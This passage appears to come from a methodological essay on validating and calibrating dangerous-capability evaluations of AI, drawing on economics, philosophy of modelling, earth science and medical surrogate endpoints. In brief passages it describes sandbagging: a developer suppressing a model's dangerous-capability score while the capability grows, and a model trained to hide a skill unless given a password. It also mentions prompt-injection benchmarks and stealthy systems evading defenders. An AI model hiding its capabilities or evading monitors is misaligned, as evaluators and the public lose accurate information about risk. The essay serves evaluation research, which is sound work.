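Kydland and Prescott were less opposed to statistics in practice than their conclusion about hypothesis tests suggests. They advise researchers to compare the real economy with the whole distribution of a model's results, and say that a deviation that is large relative to this distribution makes the model's answer less trustworthy. This is an informal hypothesis test without a stated error rate. They had also acknowledged in 1982 that their US statistics contained sampling error. But their standard for success became looser in one respect. In 1982 they wrote that the test of the theory was whether the movements of the model's variables were quantitatively consistent with those in the data. By 1994 they held that matching correlations was not the goal.

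The critics gave up the idea that a model must pass a test of its literal truth. Eichenbaum calls such testing irrelevant to how economists actually develop theories. Sims grants that economists had good reason to be unhappy with what specialist econometricians prescribed, but he thinks they can't do without formal probability in the long run. Hansen and Heckman point out that general equilibrium theory, which underlies these models, has few testable implications for data on total quantities and prices. If so, tests on such data can't decide between models by themselves, and economists need outside facts of the kind calibrators use.

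Later accounts treat calibration and statistical estimation as compatible. *Calibration* (Dawkins, Srinivasan and Whalley, 2001) describes calibrators who had begun to use statistical estimates from the same model they were calibrating, which avoids borrowing a number from a study with different assumptions. Wang's lecture slides, *Quantitative Macroeconomics* (2024), teach calibration and estimation as complementary and cite Hansen and Heckman for the point. Heckman's own slides from 2023 are less favorable to calibration. They credit it with a tight link to precisely formulated models, but describe its use of primary data as "more casual" than that of the other methods he compares.

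## When does a conclusion drawn inside a simplified model hold outside it?

By the end of the dispute over calibration, neither side required models to be literally true. But Imrohoroglu's artificial economy had shown that a model can match the chosen facts and still give the wrong answer, so something else has to justify applying a model's conclusions to the world. Economists, philosophers and earth scientists have disagreed about what that is, and someone running a dangerous-capability evaluation would have to do different things depending on whose answer they accepted.

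### Does it matter whether the assumptions are realistic?

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions rather than the realism of its assumptions. One of his examples is the formula for a falling body, s = ½gt², where s is the distance fallen, t is the time and g is a constant. The formula holds exactly in a vacuum. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and Friedman points out that people can only find out whether that is close enough to zero by dropping things. The formula is almost exactly right for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but not for a feather, or for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, even though the air is much thinner there.

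Friedman therefore treats the list of circumstances in which a formula works as part of the theory. He also claims that good theories need unrealistic assumptions, because such theories explain a great deal while leaving out nearly everything. Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, describes a heated debate in economics over such assumptions, centred on Friedman's claim and later criticisms of it.

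The philosopher Daniel Hausman answered Friedman with the example of a used car. A road test shows how the car runs on similar roads, but a buyer who plans to drive it across a desert would also want a mechanic to look at the engine. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities are in that buyer's position. They want to know about events nobody has observed, so they have no record of correct predictions to rely on and have to examine the assumptions.

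Another philosopher, Alan Musgrave, pointed out in 1981 that the same words can express different assumptions. "There are no defenders" on a cyber range might mean that defenders would make no noticeable difference, which is a factual claim and needs evidence. It might mean that the result applies only to networks that nobody defends, which is less likely to be wrong but may not be what the decision-maker asked about. Or it might be a temporary simplification that the evaluators still need to remove.

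### Why a good match doesn't prove a model right

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that no amount of agreement with data can prove that a model of a natural system is true. They were worried about models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which people were using to argue that a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada would be safe.

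In their view, proof is possible only in a closed system, where nothing outside the premises can affect the conclusion. They give the example of someone who says "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker's mother has died, so the speaker goes out. The statement was incomplete rather than false. Groundwater models are also open, because scientists measure the properties of rock at a few points and on a small scale, and fill the gaps with assumptions they can't check everywhere.

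A match with the data is also limited as evidence for a model, because several different models may match equally well and errors within one model may cancel out. For example, a model that lets too much water into the ground and too much out again can still give the right water level. Modellers often try to guard against this by tuning a model on half the data and checking it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues reply that the check usually fails and that the modellers then adjust the model again, which turns the check into more tuning. They also cite a review of five cases in which researchers compared a groundwater model's predictions with what later happened. None of the models predicted accurately. In several cases, the modellers had tuned the model on a short record that didn't cover the range of natural conditions.

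Oreskes and colleagues still think that successful predictions make a model more probable, especially if they are numerous and varied. They ask modellers to show how closely a model corresponds to the world and where it stops corresponding, and they see models mainly as guides to further research. Rykiel (1996) cites them among those who consider validation impossible, while others in the ecological literature call it essential.

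Their logical argument is sound, but they accept that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis, so the argument can't help anyone tell a good groundwater model from a bad one. The five failed forecasts, though few, are more useful because they came from models that people had already checked against data.

### Adequate for whom, and for what?

Parker (2020) thinks in *Model Evaluation* that the word "confirm" can mislead. Modellers usually know from the start that a model is false. If people treat a good match with data as support for the whole model, they may trust results that its simplifications have made unreliable. She would instead test whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose. Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to judge their models the same way.

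Parker defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose that time, even if it would often fail at other times. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way and in those circumstances are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it to predict whether the water will exceed a dangerous height at certain places within 48 hours. They follow their usual method, in a climate like today's and without power cuts. Using the model in a different climate or with a different method is a different type of use, for which it may not be adequate.

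So a model's adequacy depends on the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal together. A cyber range could be adequate for comparing a new AI system with the last one but not for deciding whether to release it. Parker also notes that a modeller may leave out a process to learn how much it contributes. An evaluator could measure the effect of defenders this way, by running the same attack with and without them.

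On Parker's account, evidence that a model succeeds in the relevant type of use would justify trusting it. Storm forecasters get such evidence whenever a hurricane comes ashore, but evaluators of biological weapons capabilities don't. They can use Parker's account to identify what evidence is missing, but not to obtain it.

The purpose can also be badly chosen. Oreskes and colleagues criticised planners of the Nevada site for calling a model adequate if it served to show compliance with federal regulations, because the regulations might be inadequate. A developer's safety policy has the same defect if it sets the threshold for action in the wrong place.

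### Isolated causes and invented worlds

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has asked which of a model's assumptions produce its result. A physicist can study the pull of gravity by rolling a polished ball down a smooth slope, where friction hardly matters. Economists use models to isolate one cause in a similar way. But their few general principles seldom yield a definite answer, so economists add assumptions that make the mathematics work, such as an economy with only two goods. The result may then come from these added assumptions and not from the cause they wanted to study.

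In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI developers, customers, funders and a regulator. When evaluators kept benchmark questions and their weights private, scores moved closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. The simulation describes everything an AI system can do with six numbers, and a score is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The researchers set the customers' needs by hand. They acknowledge that this setup partly defines the gap between scores and satisfaction, and they offer the results only as hypotheses for others to test.

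Cartwright holds that a model's result carries over to the world if it comes from a stable tendency of the cause, meaning one the cause also has in other settings. This standard is reasonable, but people usually need real-world evidence to find out which tendencies are stable, and in many cases the model was supposed to replace that evidence.

The economist Robert Sugden defended models that fall short of Cartwright's standard. One of his main examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people from two groups live on a checkerboard and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even when everyone would be content in a mixed neighbourhood, the board soon divides into separate districts. Sugden regards the checkerboard as an invented world alongside the real one, rather than a real city with details removed.

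Sugden argues that people can reason from invented cities to real ones much as they reason from some real cities to others, such as when someone who has found a pattern in Chicago and Detroit expects it in Cleveland. The inference from the checkerboard to real cities is reasonable if the invented world is credible, meaning that it could be real given what people know about how such things work. He compares this to the credibility of a realistic novel.

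A model, like a novel, can be convincing and still be wrong about the world. Oreskes and colleagues make this comparison when they discuss Cartwright's description of models as "a work of fiction", and they warn that a model may confirm people's biases. For example, an experienced reviewer might find a cyber range credible because its machines and software look like a real company's, and not notice that nobody reads its security alerts.

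### When several models agree

Changing an artificial assumption can show whether a result depends on it. The biologist Richard Levins recommended this in 1966, and philosophers call it robustness analysis. He thought no model of a population could be as general, realistic and precise as biologists would like, so they should build several models that simplify in different ways. If all the models lead to the same result, it probably doesn't come from any one simplification. Levins found, for example, that several different models led to the conclusion that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions.

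Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007), in *Computing the Perfect Model*, suggest that economic theorists often prefer a simple model that captures a few relations and leaves out or idealises everything else. The theorists can then vary the idealised parts and see which qualitative results still hold.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the simplified models Levins called "independent lies" may not be independent. If all the models imply a result and at least one of them is true, the result is true. But if all the models are false, their agreement may only reflect a shared false assumption. Levins replied that modellers should separate the part the models share from the parts that vary. Agreement across many plausible variations shows that the result comes from the shared part, and modellers then need separate evidence that the shared part is realistic.

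A developer wants to know whether an AI system could break into a network that a security team is watching. Two possible tests are a set of capture-the-flag tasks and a simulated company network. They differ in tasks, software and scoring, but neither includes defenders who try to detect and stop the attacker.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that the system lacks the necessary skill, a 30% chance that it is skilled but conspicuous, so that a security team would stop it, and a 10% chance that it is skilled and stealthy. Suppose also that skilled systems pass each of two undefended tests 90% of the time, that unskilled ones pass each 10% of the time, and that the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. A third test has defenders, and stealthy systems pass it 90% of the time, conspicuous ones 10% of the time, and unskilled ones never.

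| Tests the system has passed | Lacks the skill | Skilled but conspicuous | Skilled and stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| One without defenders | 14.3% | 64.3% | 21.4% |
| Two without defenders | 1.8% | 73.6% | 24.5% |
| Very many without defenders | About 0% | About 75% | About 25% |
| One without defenders and one with them | 0% | 25% | 75% |

The agreement between the two undefended tests almost rules out a lack of skill. But no number of such tests can raise the probability that the system is stealthy above 25%, because conspicuous systems pass them just as often. High correlations among benchmark scores have the same limitation when used as evidence about real attacks. Adding a single test with defenders is more informative than adding any number of tests without them.

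Failing both undefended tests would be much more informative, because it would lower the probability of a stealthy system from 10% to 0.2%. The tests can therefore still help rule out the capability if the elicitation was good.

### A term for what the model leaves out

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan, two statisticians, proposed in 2001 that people who fit a computer model to data should include its structural error in the equation:

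observation = ρ × η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x stands for the conditions of the observation, such as how long a ball falls, and θ for the unknown constants in the model, such as g. The model's output is η(x, θ), and ρ is a number that scales it. The discrepancy δ(x), which can vary with the conditions, is the difference that would remain between reality and the scaled output even if the constants had their best values. The noise ε changes from one measurement to the next and averages out over many measurements. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat δ as an unknown function with a probability distribution, so doubts about the model make the final answer less certain.

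Friedman's formula shows what happens without δ. Suppose someone measures g, whose true value is 9.81 metres per second squared, by dropping a light ball for exactly 2 seconds. Air resistance grows with the square of the ball's speed and limits that speed to 30 metres per second. The ball falls 18.36 metres, instead of the 19.62 it would fall in a vacuum. If each distance reading is typically off by 10 centimetres, 100 drops will give an estimate of about 9.18, with a 95% range from 9.17 to 9.19.

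This estimate is precise but wrong. The formula has no term for air resistance, so it can fit the shorter fall only with a lower g. More drops will narrow the range around the wrong value. Checking the fit won't reveal the error either, because the formula with g = 9.18 matches the average 2-second drop perfectly.

If the ball falls for only half a second, the air has less time to slow it down. The estimate from 100 drops will be about 9.77, and its range, 9.61 to 9.93, contains the true value. The experimenter could also tell from the difference between 9.18 and 9.77 that the model is missing something. But 10,000 half-second drops would narrow the range to about 9.75 to 9.78, which again misses the true value. Ignoring air resistance is safe only while the error it causes is small compared with the sampling error.

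Repeating the calculation can't reveal the effect of air, because the formula leaves air out. The discrepancy δ is a difference between the model and the world, so estimating it requires observations of the world. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, η corresponds to the test score and the observation would be success in the real activity, so evaluators can't estimate δ by running the same test more often.

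Even observations of the world may not be enough. A low g without air resistance fits the 2-second drops as well as the true g with air resistance, so the experimenter needs some outside knowledge about δ, such as that air slows the ball, and slows it more on longer falls.

### AI systems that trusted a faulty simulator

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) gave AI systems a harder version of this problem. Each system had to measure how easily heat flows through a plate of unknown material, how much heat the plate stores, and how fast it loses heat to the air. The system saw data from one heating experiment, could design four more, and fitted a simulator of heat flow to the results. It then reported each property with a range it was 95% sure contained the true value. In some tasks the simulator lacked part of the physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate,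 and nobody told the system. The "real" plate was a more detailed simulation, so Weston and colleagues knew the true values.

In one example with a glued joint, the simulator's best fit looked nearly perfect, but it underestimated conductivity by 12%. The only clue was a pattern in the small remaining errors, some of which were about 25 times as large as the noise.

Weston and colleagues tested nine systems at their default settings. When the simulator left out some of the physics, the ranges given by seven of the systems contained the true value in only 20% to 62% of cases. The ranges from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra contained it in 94% of cases, and those from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 99%. All nine systems did well on control tasks with an accurate simulator, so poor data fitting alone does not explain the seven systems' low scores.

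Several of the systems that got the properties wrong still made good predictions. Each system had to predict a measurement it could not make, at three times the heater power and duration available in its own experiments. In every run with missing physics, the measurement fell within the range stated by the current Claude systems and Astra. The faulty simulator had worked by Friedman's criterion. In Parker's terms, it was adequate for predicting temperatures but, as most of the systems used it, inadequate for measuring conductivity.

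Astra succeeded in much the same way as the experimenter who uses shorter drops. In one task, the plate's conductivity rose with temperature, but the simulator treated it as constant. The correct value at room temperature was 0.70. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 heated the plate strongly in every experiment and reported 1.2 (range 0.80 to 1.75). Astra added experiments with gentle heating, where the simulator was nearly right, and reported 0.70 (range 0.68 to 0.72). Across all the tasks with missing physics, Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, compared with about 17% for Opus, and its ranges were no wider than Opus's.

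Models that knew about the problem still didn't reliably correct for it. Even when Opus correctly named the missing physics, its ranges missed the true value in 23% of cases. Weston and colleagues also told three Claude systems that the simulator might be biased and that they should widen their ranges accordingly, but this made no difference. Telling the systems Astra's strategy brought their estimates closer to the truth, but their ranges also narrowed, so they contained the true value hardly more often. Opus did much better when it reasoned for far longer. At its second-highest reasoning setting, its ranges contained the true value in 97% of cases.

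Astra's strategy depends on finding conditions in which the simulator is nearly right, but evaluators of biological weapons capabilities may have no safe way to find such conditions.

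## How can an evaluation suite be calibrated to known facts?

Kydland and Prescott could calibrate their models to decades of national statistics. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have far fewer known facts for calibrating a suite, and most of those facts are about something milder than the harm they worry about.

### A procedure for calibration

The procedure starts with a question narrow enough to answer, such as "Could this system, working alone, break into a small company's network within a week?" rather than "Is this system dangerous?" *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* describes how SecureBio does this in biology. Each SecureBio test measures one specific capability, and a suite combines tests of the capabilities that one route of attack requires.

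The evaluators then need cases with known answers. Suppose they find 20 people who have broken into such networks in authorised security tests and 20 who have tried and failed. All 40 take the suite. The evaluators use half of each group to adjust the time limit, the tools, the pass mark and any other adjustable parts until the suite separates skilled people from unskilled ones. They then check the suite on the other half without changing it further, and report how many skilled people failed and how many unskilled people passed.

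Holding some people back for a later check matters because enough adjustments can make a worthless test look good. If three skilled and three unskilled people take a test that has nothing to do with skill, there is a 1 in 20 chance that every skilled person will outscore every unskilled one. An evaluator who tries 14 unrelated versions of such a test has about an even chance of finding at least one that separates the groups this way. That version would have only a 1 in 20 chance of separating six new people. Evaluators who readjust the suite after a failed check also need new people for the next check, or they will repeat the groundwater modellers' mistake.

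The error report should account for small samples. Even if all ten of the held-back skilled people pass, the suite may miss many skilled attackers, because a suite that misses 26% of them would still pass all ten about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the suite misses fewer than about 5%, the evaluators would need to test 59 skilled people and have all of them pass.

Internet access is a setting that can change what a score means. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined a science benchmark on which AI agents could find the paper that a question came from. Removing access to the answers lowered the score by 0.447 on a scale that runs to 1. In four other cases, known shortcuts inflated scores by between 0.447 and 1. These cases don't show how common the problem is. Evaluators who want to keep internet access because real attackers have it can give people of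 known skill the same access and use their scores to set the pass mark.

### What facts do evaluators have?

People of known skill are the easiest known cases to find. Goemans and colleagues' safety case relies on them when it compares a system with a cybersecurity apprentice. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, likewise compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, and with experts. Such comparisons can mislead because people usually acquire knowledge and practical skill together. Someone who can answer hard questions about growing viruses has probably spent years in a laboratory, but a language model that can answer them has not. A pass mark that works for people can therefore misclassify models.

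Evaluators can also build a system that certainly lacks the ability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this with R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Their system answered "unsafe" every time, so it had no ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. R-Judge's main score, called F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model finds. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, the constant answer scores

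F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the constant answer scores 0.690. This score beat five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell the two kinds of record apart to some degree. One model, o3-mini, recognised 97% of the harmless records but scored 0.702, hardly more than the constant answer. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on unsafe and harmless records, gives the constant answer 0.5, the same as guessing. This check needed no new data and exposed a fault in the scoring rule that running more models would not have revealed.

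It is harder to build a system that certainly has the ability. An evaluator could train a model to hide a harmless skill unless the user types a password, and check whether the usual elicitation recovers the skill without the password. But nobody should calibrate a test by building a system known to be able to make a biological weapon.

Outcomes observed later come closer to what evaluators want to know. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) studies them for ordinary products, where a company can compare a test score with what users did after a change. For biological weapons, these outcomes would be attacks and near misses. SecureBio warns that even these might be inconclusive, because investigators would have to show that the attacker could not have succeeded without AI. It thinks the first attackers will probably be people who were already almost capable of an attack and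 got a little help from AI.

Historical frequencies, such as the yearly number of attacks of a certain type before capable AI systems existed, also come from the real activity. They provide a baseline but don't measure what any particular model adds to it.

### Where the comparison with a thermometer fails

No accepted theory links a test score to harm the way physics links the height of mercury to temperature. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a rise from 40% to 50% on a biology test adds as much danger as a rise from 80% to 90%, or that it adds any. SecureBio points out that benchmark scores tend to rise predictably, but coding agents became popular very suddenly once they were good enough for many real tasks. It doubts that anyone can say in advance where such thresholds lie in biology.

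Evaluators also usually have fixed points only at the safe end of the scale, so they have to extend the scale beyond them, whereas a thermometer maker only fills in the marks between two fixed points.

AI developers may respond to a test that affects their business. SecureBio worries that a company could suppress its model's score on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying capability kept growing. A relationship between score and capability measured before companies had a reason to do this might then no longer hold.

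### What medicine asks of a substitute measure

Medical researchers have a similar problem and much more data. They often want to know whether a treatment prolongs life but can't wait years to find out, so they measure something that changes sooner, such as tumour size. They call this a surrogate endpoint.

In 1989 the statistician Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates. He required that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, set out the conditions that follow. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, a treatment effect on the surrogate has to change the average outcome, and the surrogate has to capture everything the treatment does to the outcome. In simplified form, the last condition is

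P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Someone who knows a patient's surrogate measurement should therefore learn nothing more about the patient's prospects from hearing which treatment the patient received.

In an uplift trial, the treatment is access to an AI system. Suppose the surrogate is whether a participant writes a good laboratory plan, and the true outcome is whether the participant succeeds in the laboratory. With these invented numbers, the surrogate fails Prentice's criterion:

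| Group | Write a good plan | Succeed with a good plan | Succeed with a poor plan | Succeed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20% | 40% | 5% | 12% |
| With AI | 60% | 10% | 5% | 8% |

The AI system triples the number of good plans, yet fewer people succeed. People who write a good plan themselves usually understand it, but people who copy one from an AI system may not, so a good plan does not predict success equally well in the two groups.

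*Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials* (2015) points out that a surrogate can meet the criterion and still mislead. Suppose participants score 1, 2 or 3 on a test, and their chance of success depends only on that score: 10%, 40% or 45%, respectively. Without AI, everyone scores 2. With AI, 60% of people score 3, but the system misleads the other 40%, who score 1. The average score rises from 2.0 to 2.2, but the success rate falls from 40% to 31%. Evaluators should therefore report the distribution of scores as well as the average.

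Few researchers expect to meet Prentice's standard exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* says his main requirement is probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". Many researchers now compare many trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. They report this as R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the surrogate predicts. Some agencies set a minimum R², though *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) describes the criteria researchers choose as reasonable but arbitrary. Regulators can also grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. Weir and Taylor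 would like more such conditional approvals, followed by trials that measure the final outcome.

Schultzberg proves that a surrogate can succeed across trials without meeting Prentice's criterion, and can meet the criterion without succeeding across trials. Success across trials matters more for decisions about new AI models. Within a trial of any one model, laboratory success might depend only on the quality of the plan. But if a good plan helps a lot with some models and hardly at all with others, the model that improves plans the most may not give the most uplift.

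Noise can also make a good surrogate look bad. In Schultzberg's example, the true R² is 0.6, but only 80% of the variation in measured test effects and 50% of the variation in measured outcomes is real, so the observed R² is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Researchers can correct for this if they know how large the measurement errors are. In 183 experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, however, Schultzberg found only a weak relationship between test effects and real outcomes even though both were measured precisely, so noise was not the cause. His decision rule allows a change without a real trial only if the risk of a mistake is low enough, and none of the 183 met that condition.

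### Predicting uplift from cheap tests

SecureBio ranks four kinds of evidence about biological risk from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, evaluations, real-world uplift studies, and incidents and near misses. It compares evaluations to laboratory studies of a drug, which are stronger evidence than reasoning about how the drug should work but weaker than a clinical trial.

SecureBio proposes to connect evaluations with uplift studies through "correlates of uplift", named after correlates of protection, the immune measurements that vaccine researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine will work. Researchers would record how participants in a laboratory trial used the AI system and where they went wrong. If one model warned participants about a common mistake and another didn't, the researchers would look for a benchmark task that shows the same difference. A few well-run trials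 could then help researchers interpret many cheap tests on later models.

*Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* describes how vaccine researchers have adapted Prentice's criteria to correlates of protection. For uplift, the corresponding conditions would be that AI access raises laboratory success, that it raises the test score, that people with higher scores succeed more often, and that AI access doesn't help predict success once the score is known. A trial provides little evidence about the last two conditions if hardly anyone succeeds.

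One reader of SecureBio's essay liked the idea but expected it to be difficult. Researchers could find questions in the trial's chat logs that a newer model would answer better, but they would still have to guess whether a better answer would have changed what the participant did, and whether they would then have succeeded.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical version, in which researchers fit an equation to the models that have already been through uplift trials:

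uplift = β₁ × benchmark₁ + β₂ × benchmark₂ + …

Each β is the change in predicted uplift when the score on that benchmark rises by one point. Researchers can then forecast a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and reserve trials with people for spot checks and for models whose forecast exceeds a threshold. Schultzberg's work suggests choosing the spot checks at random. If researchers only run trials on models with high forecasts, they will never find out that the equation has started to give dangerous models low forecasts.

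Vaccaro and colleagues don't state how accurate this equation has to be. For safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, they suggest an R² above 0.25 on cases not used in the fitting. An R² of 0.25 makes the typical prediction error only about 13% smaller than from guessing the average every time. In their appendix, they require only a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06 and reduces the typical error by about 3%. Either standard could help researchers discard useless tasks, but neither is strict enough to justify releasing a model without a trial.

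Researchers would also have to fit the equation to very little data, and the data are inconsistent. Vaccaro and colleagues list public trials in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an uplift of 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in another, and only the higher figure was statistically significant. The equation would predict the same uplift for both trials because a model's benchmark scores don't change between them.

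### Three points on a line

Suppose three models score 40, 55 and 70 on a benchmark and give uplifts of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in trials. Uplift rises by exactly 0.2 for every 15 points on the benchmark. If this linear trend continues, a model that scores 100 will give an uplift of 1.8.

The perfect fit is no evidence that the line continues. Writing s for the score, the following formula also passes through all three points, whatever number someone chooses for c:

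uplift = 1 + (s − 40)/75 + c(s − 40)(s − 55)(s − 70)

| Value of c | Uplift at 40 | Uplift at 55 | Uplift at 70 | Uplift at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.000005 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0 (the straight line) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.00004 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 5.0 |

Uplift could plausibly stay at 1.4 if people's clumsiness in the laboratory becomes the main obstacle. It could plausibly reach 5.0, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect large enough to worry about, if models suddenly become good enough to find faults in failed experiments. Between scores of 40 and 70, the curve that reaches 5.0 stays within about 0.05 of the straight line, so researchers might not be able to tell the two apart even with many more trials in that range.

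Holding back a point to test the fit doesn't help here. A line through the first two points predicts the third perfectly, but this only checks the line at 70, and evaluators want to know what happens near 100. They need a trial of a model near 100, or a reason from outside the data to expect one shape of curve rather than another.

The forecast would be poor even if the relationship were a straight line. If each measured uplift is typically off by 0.3, which is modest given that the same model scored 1.5 and 2.1, the 95% range for the uplift at 100 is about 0.5 to 3.1. Within that range, the system could hinder its users or triple their performance.

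### When tests agree with each other

Researchers who have no outside facts to compare test results with often check whether the tests agree with each other. Tests of the same ability should agree, which psychologists call convergent validity, and tests of different abilities should agree less, which they call discriminant validity.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers claimed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four whose scores depended heavily on the answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks rank the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

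Capability benchmarks agreed with each other, but reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as much as with other reasoning benchmarks. Many safety benchmarks, such as those for bias, agreed only weakly with each other, even when they claimed to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that those benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several parts that aren't correlated.

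They also looked at answers to individual questions. For a pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the results and predicted them twice, once with a single ability per model covering both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They measured the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised this chance by only about 0.01 for pairs that combined reasoning with knowledge. The increase was 0.06 for pairs that combined refusing harmful requests with not refusing harmless ones, so the method can detect a difference between abilities when there is one.

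Some of the agreement came from how the benchmarks score answers. Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement. Two biology tests could therefore agree because both are multiple-choice.

They acknowledge that their comparisons between concepts don't remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a model's score on almost any test. The bias benchmark BBQ shows how this can mislead people. One question describes a man and a woman who both often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than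 to their ranking on other bias tests.

Wang and colleagues found a similar lack of agreement when they ranked 18 models on three tests of AI agents' safety: R-Judge; AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes; and InjecAgent, which measures whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in its data. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was the safest model on AgentHarm but the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well without refusing anything. The disagreement doesn't make any of the tests invalid, because they measure different behaviours, but one can't replace another.

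Wang and colleagues also show that a correlation based on only a few models can be misleading. With seven models, the rank correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64, which suggested that models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. With 18 models, it was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, they got a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, in either direction, a quarter of the time. An equation for uplift would have to rely on similarly few models.

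After allowing for general knowledge, the strongest agreement was a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of whether users can trick a model into helping with forbidden requests. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, and both use OpenAI models as graders. The result supports the claim that AgentHarm measures such compliance, but not that it measures safety in general.

### Does a benchmark predict anything else?

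Predictive validity is closer to calibration, because it compares a test with something outside the test. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) examined whether four common-sense benchmarks predict how well 23 models from six families, such as Llama and Gemma, do on eight other tasks that should require common sense. They fitted an equation to the results from five families, used it to predict the results of the sixth, and repeated this for each family. This is a stricter check than holding back individual models, because models in the same family resemble each other.

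The benchmarks were useful for some tasks. Predictions that combined them with model size and other test scores had an R² of 0.48 for questions about characters with false beliefs and 0.45 for questions about physical plausibility. For detecting sarcasm and for a test of how people feel in social situations, R² was negative, meaning that the predictions were worse than guessing the average. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average. When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and general ability and corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the correlations was statistically significant.

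Some of these failures may be due to noise, since the task about feelings had only 31 questions and accuracy on so few is typically off by about 9 percentage points. The models were also fairly old, and the outcomes were tests rather than real work. Still, the results are a reason not to expect a test to predict a task just because the two share a label. Researchers had also reworded or filtered all four benchmarks to fix known faults, but the revised versions predicted the other tasks no better overall.

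### How much are ten agreeing tests worth?

If agreeing tests share mistakes, multiplying their likelihood ratios overstates the evidence. For the average of k equally noisy tests, statisticians can calculate how many unrelated tests would be equally precise:

equivalent number of unrelated tests = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between the tests' errors. If r is 0.7, ten tests give about as much information as 1.4 tests with uncorrelated errors, and adding more tests can't raise that number above 1/r, or about 1.43. If r is 0.2, ten tests give about as much information as 3.6 such tests.

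Evaluators can't calculate r from a table of scores alone. Two tests may rank models alike because both measure the same ability accurately, but two multiple-choice tests may also agree because both reward general knowledge, even if both are wrong about the danger. To separate the correlation between errors from the correlation between correct results, evaluators need to know the true ability of at least some of the systems, and they relied on agreement because they lacked that information. They can still make shared errors less likely by choosing tests with different formats, graders and tasks.

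Evaluators also can't set a pass mark from agreement between rankings. Even if ten tests all rank system A above B and B above C, all three systems may be dangerous, or none may be. To set a pass mark, evaluators would need to know the real ability of at least one of the systems, or of people who took the same tests.

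## What can a statistical test establish about an evaluation result?

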